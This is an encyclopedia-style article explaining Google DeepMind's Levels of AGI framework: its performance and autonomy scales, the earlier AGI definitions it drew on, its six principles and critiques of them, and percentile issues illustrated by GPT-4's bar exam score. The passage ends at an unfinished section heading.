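# Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: performance, generality and autonomy

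## What the framework is and which definitions of AGI it answered

Levels of AGI is a framework for rating artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how well they perform compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. It has a separate scale for how much of the work people hand over to them. Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the framework in November 2023. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, directs the laboratory's research on human-AI interaction. Her co-authors were Allan Dafoe, Clement Farabet, Aleksandra Faust, Noah Fiedel, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Tris Warkentin and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

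*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) starts from the loose sense of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, unlike a chess engine, which does one thing. The ambition to build such a system is as old as the field, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about a year before the paper appeared, made general intelligence a practical question because one program could passably converse, summarise, translate and write computer code. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that gains these abilities by learning from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next.

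The framework has five tiers of performance above Level 0 (No AI): Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), Expert (at least the 90th), Exceptional (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Each tier has a Narrow and a General version. "Levels of AGI" rated AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman Narrow AI and the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". A system that is both General and Superhuman is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). A separate scale of six autonomy levels, from No AI to AI as an Agent, describes how a person and a machine can divide the work.

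### One word, many thresholds

Before this framework, people mostly treated AGI as a single line that a system either had or had not crossed, and they drew the line in different places. Morris and colleagues write that asking 100 AI experts to define the term would likely produce "100 related but different definitions". The definition matters because companies name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict its date, and some researchers treat it as the point where extreme risks begin. In 2023 some experts saw "sparks" of AGI in the newest language models, some expected AI to outperform people broadly within about a decade, and some held that AGI had already arrived. Without a shared definition, nobody could tell how much of this disagreement was about the systems and how much was about the term. Morris (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that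 the framework is meant to give researchers, policymakers and others the common terms they need to talk clearly about progress and risk.

People have continued to disagree about how to define AGI since the paper was published. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer updated in July 2026, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across *any* task, a much higher bar than "most", and report no consensus among academics. Johnson reports for the University of California San Diego that four academics there have argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that he no longer thinks of AGI as "like a moment in time".

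### The nine earlier definitions

Morris and colleagues examined the strengths and faults of nine existing formulations and drew from them six principles for a usable definition. Not all nine are strictly definitions of AGI. Two are older than the term, and Morris and colleagues call some "AGI-adjacent".

The oldest definition is Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a person exchanges text with a hidden partner and judges whether it is a human or a machine. Morris and colleagues object that in practice the test often shows how easy it is to fool people, and that language models already pass some versions of it. But they keep Turing's approach of asking what a machine can do instead of whether it thinks.

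In 1980, the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the thesis, which he opposed, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. "Levels of AGI" criticizes this criterion as impractical because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply it.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can take on essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Levels of AGI* does not object to the second condition, which concerns ability. It rejects the comparison with the brain as a requirement because transformers, the neural network design behind modern language models, succeed without learning as humans do.

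Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI among computer scientists in 2001, using it to mean a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The paper, which Legg co-wrote with seven others, criticises this definition for not specifying which tasks or which people. Its levels compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, but the paper leaves the list of tasks as an open question.

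Murray Shanahan's definition, from a 2015 book on the technological singularity, emphasizes learning. It describes AGI as a system that was not built for specific tasks and can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. This is the only one of the nine definitions for which Morris and colleagues name a strength and no weakness, although "as a human" leaves open the same question of which human.

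Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a regular critic of large claims about language models, asked for an intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person. He attached five trials:

- understand a film
- understand a novel
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write a 10,000-line program without bugs
- turn mathematical proofs in ordinary language into symbolic form

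*Levels of AGI* welcomes a definition that comes with a benchmark, a set of tasks with agreed scoring on which researchers can compare systems, but questions whether five tasks are enough. Passing all five would not show that a system is an AGI, though failing some of them may show that it is not. The kitchen task also requires a robot body, which most of the other definitions do not.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on performance and offers economic value as a possible measure. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They also object that economic value appears only after a system is deployed, and a capable system may stay unused for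 legal, ethical or social reasons. This second objection is weaker against the charter's exact wording, which concerns outperforming people at work, not the money that results. The charter also makes autonomy part of the definition, while the DeepMind framework puts it on a separate scale. OpenAI restated its mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which uses the term AGI without defining it.

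Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial capable intelligence" and a test for it in his book *The Coming Wave*. In the version described in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), the machine gets $100,000 and an instruction to turn it into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Morris and colleagues call this narrower than OpenAI's definition, and they worry that a system whose only target is profit might reach it in ways its makers would not want. They do approve of using a long task with many steps that people value in the real world. The test is a little odd to find on a list of AGI definitions, because Suleyman wrote that he did not want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such. In a press account reproduced in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, he presents capable intelligence as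 a nearer and more useful goal than AGI.

The last formulation came only weeks before the framework, in October 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the leading language models, including GPT-4 and Claude, were already AGIs. Their reasons were that the models could discuss almost anything, work in many languages, handle more than text and pick up a task from a few examples. Marcus (2023) rejected the claim within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that performance must be measured too, because a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough.

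*Levels of AGI* places several of the nine definitions on its scale rather than choosing one. It matches Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, and calls Competent AGI "probably the best catch-all" for many others, including those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman. It assigns no level to the definitions of Turing, Searle, Gubrud or Marcus. The omission makes sense for the first three, which depend on imitation, consciousness and the brain respectively, but Marcus's definition seems to fit Competent AGI well enough.

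The match with OpenAI's charter is the most debatable. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the typical worker (the 50th percentile), which would put the charter near Competent AGI, or nearly all workers (the 99th percentile). Morris and colleagues read the phrase as a threshold for replacing labour and choose the second meaning.

This scale mostly resolves the dispute of October 2023. AGI had arrived only at the lowest tier, so each side could be right about the level it had in mind. The drawback is that "AGI" now covers everything from a 2023 chatbot to a machine that outperforms every human. An early press report in The Decoder was headlined *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, and anyone who missed the word "emerging" would have read it as the claim that *Levels of AGI* had just disputed.

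### The model: levels of driving automation

The idea of levels came from a car standard that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, issued in January 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels. In the April 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, the levels are No Driving Automation (0), Driver Assistance (1), Partial (2), Conditional (3), High (4) and Full Driving Automation (5).

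The levels of driving automation differ in how they divide the work between the system and the driver. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver still watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving, including watching the road, but the driver must respond when it requests help. A Level 4 system copes even if the driver does not respond, but only in some kinds of driving, and a Level 5 system copes wherever a human driver could. According to SAE International's 2014 summary sheet, *Automated Driving*, the levels were meant to give engineers, lawyers, journalists and the public common terms and end the confusion among them. They succeeded as a vocabulary. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, and the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking called the standard the de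 facto global one.

Morris and colleagues hoped their framework would do the same for AGI. They wanted each level to have its own benchmarks, list of new risks and consequences for how people work with the machine.

The SAE and DeepMind schemes both use levels, but they assign them differently. An SAE level follows from the roles that the designers intended for the driver and the system. A driver who stops watching the road in a Level 1 car still has the role of driver, so an engineer can assign the level from the design. A DeepMind performance level depends on how a system's measured ability compares with that of a population of skilled people, and Morris and colleagues did not build the benchmark needed to measure it. The SAE standard also covers only driving, a task with known limits, while the tasks of a general system have no such limits.

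The autonomy scale is the closer match to the SAE levels, because both describe a division of labour between person and machine. SAE International applies its levels to whichever feature is engaged, so the same car can operate at different levels on one trip. Morris and colleagues similarly expect people to use one AI system at different autonomy levels in different circumstances. They rate capability separately, and estimate that a car at SAE Level 5 would be a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI.

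### Versions of the paper

*Levels of AGI: Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* first appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 4 November 2023. A revision of 5 January 2024 added references and minor clarifications after feedback. Its table of example systems includes Gemini, which Google announced in December 2023, after the first version appeared. It is therefore worth checking which version a quotation comes from.

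Two more revisions followed in May and June 2024. In July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, published the work as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. The abstract of that version, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), no longer included the hope that the levels would be useful in the way the levels of autonomous driving are, but the body of the paper kept the comparison.

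The revision of 24 September 2025 renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". It did not reassess any systems, and the assessment is still dated September 2023. The label "not yet achieved" beside Expert AGI in the 2025 text therefore applies to models two years older than the revision.

Google DeepMind's later paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the levels a first step. It describes a continuing lack of empirical grounding that makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to write effective rules.

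## The six principles behind the scheme

Morris and colleagues argue that any definition of AGI should meet six criteria, which they drew from the strengths and faults of the nine earlier definitions. Two of these, one on generality and performance and one on the path to AGI, led them to design the framework as a matrix of levels with no single endpoint. The other four concern what a test of AGI should examine.

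### Capabilities, not processes

The first principle is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Part of the reason is practical, as with Searle's "strong AI". An examiner can check whether a program has translated a contract correctly, but not whether it understood the contract. Another reason is that a system's abilities determine its effects on people. An AGI therefore need not think as humans do, or be conscious or sentient (able to have feelings). Morris and colleagues add in a footnote that research into the inner workings of neural networks may eventually supply measures of process that a future definition could use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* keeps the principle on the grounds that it avoids prescribing any one way of building AI.

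François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the main challenge to this approach four years before the framework appeared. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that a score on a task measures skill, which is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can raise it by building in knowledge of the task ("priors") or supplying huge amounts of practice ("experience"). Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores game situations with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by using the action for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, this table could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

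OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, came close to being a real case. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

People treat skill as evidence of intelligence in one another, and Chollet explains why this works. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The inference fails for a machine that got its skill from its programmers or from a huge number of examples.

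Chollet's alternative defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. In his formal version, an intelligent system trains on a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed set of abilities for that task, which examiners then test on new situations. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The definition attributes intelligence to the system that produced the skill program, not to the program itself.

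*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary written as a dialogue, accepts this definition only in part. It doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

Morris and colleagues accept part of Chollet's argument and cite him when they list the ability to learn new skills among the things an AGI benchmark should test. They reason that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. This fits Chollet's view that a task demonstrates intelligence only if it is a "meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks.

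A learning test does not conflict with the first principle. An examiner could give a person and a machine the same unfamiliar task, with the same instructions and number of examples, and compare their results without looking inside the machine. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the focus on learning efficiency as a shift from outcomes to processes, but Chollet still infers efficiency from outcomes, namely the scores a system reaches after a known amount of preparation.

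The requirement as Morris and colleagues state it falls short of this test, though. They ask whether a system can learn but don't limit how much data it may use, so a system could pass whether it needs an afternoon of practice or thousands of years. They are also inconsistent about how important learning is. In the third principle they call metacognitive abilities, including learning, "key prerequisites" for generality, but when they discuss testing, they leave open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks to reach a given level. If it need not, a system could earn its rating on "most tasks" while failing at learning.

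*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* partly closes this gap. It lists learning as one of ten separate faculties, so strong scores on the others cannot hide weak learning, and it compares the machine with people who take the same tests under the same conditions. It also calls for private, unseen test questions, which make it harder for a system to score well by training on the test. But Burnell and his co-authors report large gaps in the existing tests of learning and metacognition, and their comparison does not adjust for how much the machine knew beforehand.

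The learning requirement can significantly affect a system's rating. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model that can search the web and run code. Asked to play chess, this system would download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level, although language models alone are mediocre players. Under the first principle, that counts as superhuman chess. But the system could not learn new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in an actual model. GPT-5 scored 0% on storing new information in long-term memory, but got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

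The four San Diego academics who consider AGI already here defend the opposite view to Chollet's. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue for judging machines by the kind of evidence that people use for each other. As Johnson describes it, they set out three tiers of evidence:

- basic literacy and adequate conversation
- gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields
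- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

They conclude that the leading language models have already reached the second tier. Chollet's point about chess applies here, because success in an olympiad is good evidence of general intelligence in a teenager with a few years of training, but weaker evidence in a program that has read most of the published solutions. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), in a version revised to address the *Nature* article, makes the related objection that tiers of tests cannot establish general intelligence unless they all measure the same property.

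*Levels of AGI* is less exposed to both objections because it claims less. A rating of Competent AGI is a claim about performance on most cognitive tasks, not about a single underlying property. Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure when the task is the end goal. An employer deciding whether to automate bookkeeping, or a government worried about misuse, has reason to care about a system's skill however the developers obtained it. Chollet's objection matters most for the word "general", which suggests that the system will also cope with tasks nobody thought to test, a claim that requires a learning test.

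### Generality and performance

All nine definitions emphasise generality to some degree, but some leave out how well the system must perform. Morris and colleagues require both generality and performance. If only performance counted, a protein-folding program would rank near the top of the scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted the chatbots of 2023 as AGI on generality alone.

The main difficulty is that assessing generality requires a list of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to "human-level intelligence" as a definition because people differ widely, and because there is "no canonical distribution of tasks", no agreed way to combine abilities into one result and no fixed budget of resources. It concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot serve as the basis of a theory. The objection also applies to the levels, since the same language model might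 be rated Competent on a list with many writing exercises and few spatial puzzles, but only Emerging if the balance were reversed.

Chollet offers a partial reply, even though he rejects AGI as an absolute goal. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Results on different athletic tests tend to go together, so "fit" is a meaningful word, but a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding short routes on a map but much worse at finding the longest, and they can barely handle shapes in four dimensions. "General" can therefore only mean general across some range of tasks, and Chollet argues that tasks relevant to humans are the only range researchers can usefully assess at present. This supports Morris and colleagues' choice of people as the yardstick, but it doesn't settle which human tasks to include or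 how to weigh them, and Morris and colleagues leave those questions open.

A sociological comparison may still be enough for their purpose. Regulators and engineers can work with a convention, as they do with the levels of driving automation, as long as someone settles it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI against several criteria, gives the framework a high mark for making generality an explicit dimension, but only partial credit for testability, because Morris and colleagues describe what a benchmark should be like but don't supply one.

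Other researchers accept both dimensions but want a finer scale for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the choice between narrow and general with several levels. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their proposal as a criticism of the framework. The proposal is consistent with the framework, since the reasons for grading performance also support grading generality.

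### Cognitive and metacognitive, but not physical, tasks

Morris and colleagues use "cognitive tasks" to mean non-physical ones. They leave physical tasks out of the requirements for AGI because most earlier definitions did so and because robotics seems to lag behind other kinds of AI. Being able to cook and repair pipes as well would make a system more general, but it could be an AGI without those abilities.

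Supporters of embodiment, the view that general intelligence needs a body, make two arguments. The practical argument is that many people want AGI to be able to do anything a person can do, and much of what people do involves moving things around. The developmental argument is that a system learns what objects, forces and places are by acting among them, and general intelligence will not emerge in a system that has never done so. Supporters can accept that disembodied programs can match people at particular intellectual tasks, but they claim that the full range is out of reach without a body.

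Morris and colleagues concede that the argument about development may be right for some cognitive tasks, in which case embodiment may be critical to some paths toward AGI. But that would be a fact about how to build an AGI, so the definition would not need to mention it. If a body is necessary for understanding the physical world, a system without one will fail the cognitive tasks that depend on that understanding. If such a system passes them, it has gained the understanding some other way. This reply works only if the benchmark includes such tasks, since a set of written exams could miss the weakness.

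Morris and colleagues have a weaker answer to the argument about usefulness. Because their definition leaves out physical tasks, even an ASI might be unable to change a nappy, and anyone who reads "Competent AGI" as "able to do half of all jobs" will overestimate what such a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which does not obviously exclude manual labour.

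Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude motor skills and touch, for the clearer reason that they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The boundary is hard to draw, though. Their own test battery includes reaction times and how quickly a system can move a mouse pointer, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists motor movements, alongside speech and text, under the faculty of generating outputs. A sensible reading is that the exclusion covers strength, dexterity and hardware, while planning a physical action remains a cognitive task.

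The metacognitive half of the principle gets less attention but is more demanding. Morris and colleagues want a system to learn new skills and to know when to ask a person for help, which requires it to judge its own abilities accurately. They also include theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want, though they note that some psychologists classify it as social cognition instead. They link these abilities to safety as well as generality. A system that cannot tell when a task is beyond its abilities will not know when to hand it back, and a system with a poor model of its user may do something the user did not want.

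### Potential, not deployment, and ecological validity

The fourth principle is that a system qualifies by demonstrating the required abilities, whether or not anyone has released it. Morris and colleagues point out that a capable system may stay unused, which is also their objection to measuring AGI by economic value. They accept a definition that requires a system to be able to replace workers, but not one that requires it to have done so. The principle also lets examiners test dangerous abilities, such as deception or advanced biochemistry, in an isolated environment.

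Narayanan and Kapoor call it "a category error" to test a system in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. In their example, whether AI can do a medical researcher's work depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think it should not. But a surgeon who loses her licence still knows how to operate. The example conflates ability with permission, which the fourth principle is meant to separate.

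Their better argument is about evidence. Laboratories cannot reproduce the complexity of real workplaces, so until people use AI widely, nobody will know whether it could do the work even in theory. If that is right, the potential that Morris and colleagues want to measure exists, but examiners cannot observe it.

Their answer is the fifth principle, ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble real tasks that people value economically, socially or artistically. They accept that this may mean replacing easily automated measures with open-ended or interactive tasks that need human judgement to score. This narrows the gap between laboratory and workplace, though Narayanan and Kapoor would say it cannot close it.

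The fourth principle excludes deployment from the definition of AGI, yet Morris and colleagues later recommend benchmarks that approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance". The two positions are mostly compatible because they use "deployment" in different senses. The fourth principle concerns release, a legal and commercial event. Deployed performance is how well the system works under ordinary conditions, with typical users, a real interface and messy instructions. Researchers can study it before release by recruiting ordinary users for a trial.

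Part of the conflict remains, because it is unclear whose results should set the rating. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but say it may be only Competent in practice because most people cannot write good enough prompts. By their own advice on benchmarks, the lower rating should be the official one. They could reasonably report both, but the matrix has room for only one.

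The same question comes up with the software around a model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and examiners may be unable to separate them. Burnell and his co-authors admit that this has the awkward effect of giving the same model a higher score when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They treat tests in the intended workplace as a separate complement to the cognitive tests. Cognitive tests help explain why a system fails, while workplace tests inform the decision to release it and help predict its economic effects. This division seems cleaner than using one benchmark to measure both potential and practical performance.

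Workplace tests would also pick up things that a percentile score leaves out. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Reliability is one likely cause. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), he and Kapoor are among the co-authors of a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. Two systems can both get 90% of cases right, and one of them can fail on the same recognisable kind of case every time while the other fails at random. A user can work around the first far more easily. (Morris and colleagues do mention reliability, when they fault language models for not being "reliably correct", but their performance levels have no separate place for it.)

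### The path to AGI, not a single endpoint

The sixth principle is the reason the framework has levels. One benefit of levels, according to Morris and colleagues, is that policymakers can consider nearer risks as well as the extreme ones people associate with the end of the path to AGI. Chollet had similarly argued in 2019 that general intelligence is a spectrum and not something a system "either possesses or lacks".

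A scale also makes it harder to move the goalposts. With a single threshold, sceptics can raise it each time a system gets close, and companies can lower it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* agrees that having several levels helps, but gives the scheme only partial credit because there is no procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so Google DeepMind can change them at its discretion.

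Two critiques from 2025 go further and question whether AGI is worth defining at all. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by sixteen researchers, identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus**: people share the word and assume they share a goal.
- **Supercharging bad science**: vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
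- **Presuming value-neutrality**: political and ethical choices pass as technical ones.
- **Goal lottery**: money, fashion or luck selects the goals, and merit does not.
- **Generality debt**: the promise of a flexible tool postpones decisions about what it is for.
- **Normalised exclusion**: many communities and academic disciplines have no say.

They recommend specific goals, many goals instead of one, and wider participation in choosing them.

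Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use *Levels of AGI* as an example of the best opposing view, that better definitions could avoid the traps. They credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding the illusion of consensus by bringing disagreements about AGI into the open. They also allow that standards modelled on the driving levels could make values explicit, since a standard has to specify which risks it addresses. But they think this does not go far enough. They argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that "intelligence" and "general" sound so promising in ordinary speech that careful definitions cannot stop companies and commentators from using the words to ask for money and power.

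Morris and colleagues could answer that they are measuring AGI, not recommending it. They describe human-level intelligence as a north-star goal "for many in our field", and a scale can also be useful to people who would rather AI development stopped halfway up it. This is a fair reply to the complaint about a single vision, although "the path to AGI" is an odd phrase for a neutral scale. It does not address generality debt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, and cite research suggesting that broad benchmarks are collections of unrelated tasks that do not always match what users need. This puts the second principle in tension with the fifth, and Morris and colleagues have not yet chosen the tasks that would show whether both can hold. Morris and colleagues ask for contributions from other organisations and disciplines, as the critics recommend,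 but all eight of them worked for one company.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is a clear or actionable threshold, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their position. They argue that the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate, but that AGI's arrival would be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects. No level of ability has special significance, so observers would disagree about whether a system had reached AGI, as they did about o3. Its economic effects would depend on new products, training, reorganised firms and changes in law, which took decades with electricity and computing. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people grant by deciding what the system may do.

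A graded scale avoids part of this criticism. Morris and colleagues do not claim that one threshold matters above all others, and they make much the same distinction between capability and power. They rate autonomy separately and say that capability makes an autonomy level possible without determining it. But they also write that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved", which is the kind of claim that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. For these critics, replacing one milestone with five helps only if reaching a level gives a business or government a reason to act differently. That would require the benchmarks and lists of risks that Morris and colleagues promise for each level under the sixth principle, and they provide only a sketch of the risks.

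Narayanan and Kapoor's position has weak points too. They concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and they want early-warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture it. This is true of the levels, although Morris and colleagues suggest that the ability to learn new skills may speed up progress from one level to the next. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI systems acting as oracles. Such systems would seem to be AGI, or close to it. If so, part of the dispute is about the word and how quickly the effects will arrive, rather than what the machines will be able to do.

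Google DeepMind has not consistently followed the sixth principle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists Morris, Dafoe and Legg among its authors, calls AGI a "critical milestone" and describes a system with all human cognitive abilities as "a historic moment and a philosophical milestone".

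## Performance tiers and the percentile of skilled adults

Each of the five performance tiers compares a system's results on a task with those of a particular group of people.

| Level | Condition | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The tool contains no AI | None |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | People without the skill |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Adults who have the skill |
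| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Adults who have the skill |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Adults who have the skill |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | Everyone |

A system at the 90th percentile of a group does better than 90% of its members. Level 0 covers ordinary software such as calculators and compilers, as well as services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work behind a computer interface.

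The comparison group changes between Levels 1 and 2, and again at Level 5. An Emerging system only has to match someone who lacks the skill, while systems from Competent to Exceptional are compared with adults who have it. In the paper's example of English writing, only adults who are literate and fluent in English count. At Level 5, the group becomes all humans. This change matters less, because a system that beats everyone who has a skill will normally beat everyone who lacks it too. It does add children, so a twelve-year-old chess prodigy counts at Level 5 but not at Level 4.

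The tier definitions leave two gaps near the bottom. A system that outscores 40% of professional translators is far more than "somewhat better" than someone who doesn't know the language, but it isn't Competent. So Emerging can only sensibly be read as covering everything up to the median skilled adult, which makes it a very wide tier for any skill that takes years to learn. An AI system that does worse than an unskilled person has no level, because Level 0 is for tools without AI.

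### A worked example

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 adults can read circuit diagrams, and that each of them outscores all of the other 900 on a test of this skill. An AI system takes the test and outscores the 900 unskilled adults and 40 of the skilled ones. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it outperforms 94% of adults, but it is only at the 40th percentile of skilled adults, so it is not Competent.

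The conversion is simple. If a share *s* of adults has the skill, and the system outscores a share *A* of all adults, then its percentile among skilled adults is (*A* − (1 − *s*)) / *s*. Here that is (0.94 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.40. The same formula run backwards gives the percentile of *all* adults that a system needs to reach each tier:

| Share of adults with the skill | Competent | Expert | Exceptional |
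|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60th | 92nd | 99.2nd |
| 10% | 95th | 99th | 99.9th |
| 1% | 99.5th | 99.9th | 99.99th |

So the choice of group makes little difference for a common skill and an enormous difference for a rare one. If one adult in a hundred has the skill, a system can outscore 99% of adults without beating a single person who has it. (Real skills do not separate people this cleanly. Some untrained people outscore weak practitioners, which narrows the difference.)

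No single person meets this rule's standard for a general system. A good lawyer usually can't translate Korean or debug a database. A Competent AGI would be at least as good as the median lawyer at legal work, the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming, if the list of tasks includes those skills.

Morris and colleagues justify their Expert rating for DALL-E 2 by saying that its images are better than most people can draw. This compares DALL-E 2 with all adults, but their own rule calls for a comparison with adults who can draw.

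### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI faced this problem eight months before the framework appeared. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, as 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, or about the 10th percentile. On the DeepMind scale, the 90th percentile is the threshold for Expert.

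The examiners do not publish percentiles for this exam, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) reports that the closest he found to a source was a footnote by the researchers who had run the simulated exam, which relied on a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The chart for the February 2019 sitting in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time.

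Martínez then compared the same score with other groups. His estimates of GPT-4's percentile were:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The abstract gives 48 instead of 45 for the whole exam among people who passed. In his conversion table, 48 is the value for a score of 300, slightly above GPT-4's score.

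The February and July figures come from official charts for Illinois. No chart exists for first-time takers, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He took the mean, 287.6 points, from published data and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate and pass mark. About 62% of that curve lies below 298. To get the figure for people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, which cuts off the lowest 31%. That leaves (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. The example of the 1,000 adults uses the same calculation, with unskilled adults in place of the candidates who failed.

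Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Eric Martínez favours comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers or, if the percentile is meant to compare it with an actual lawyer, with people who pass. The skilled-adult rule points to the people who passed, because the profession uses the exam to decide who has the skill. On that reading, GPT-4 was comfortably Competent on multiple choice but only Emerging on the essays. It fell just short of Competent on the whole exam, so changing the comparison group lowers its overall rating from Expert to Emerging.

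VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion. His estimates for first-time takers and for people who passed depend on several assumptions, including that New York's spread of scores holds elsewhere, but the drop from 90 to 68 does not, since it comes from using the July chart instead of the February one.

The rating also depends on how the examiner prompts the model. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result almost exactly (75.6% of answers correct, against 75.7% originally). GPT-4 then scored 70.9% with a minimal prompt to answer each question and 79.5% with a prompt that included sample questions and answers. Among people who passed the bar, GPT-4 ranks at the 48th percentile with the minimal prompt and the 82nd with the fuller one. As with DALL-E 2, whoever assigns the tier has to decide whether it reflects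 the system's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.

### Who counts as skilled

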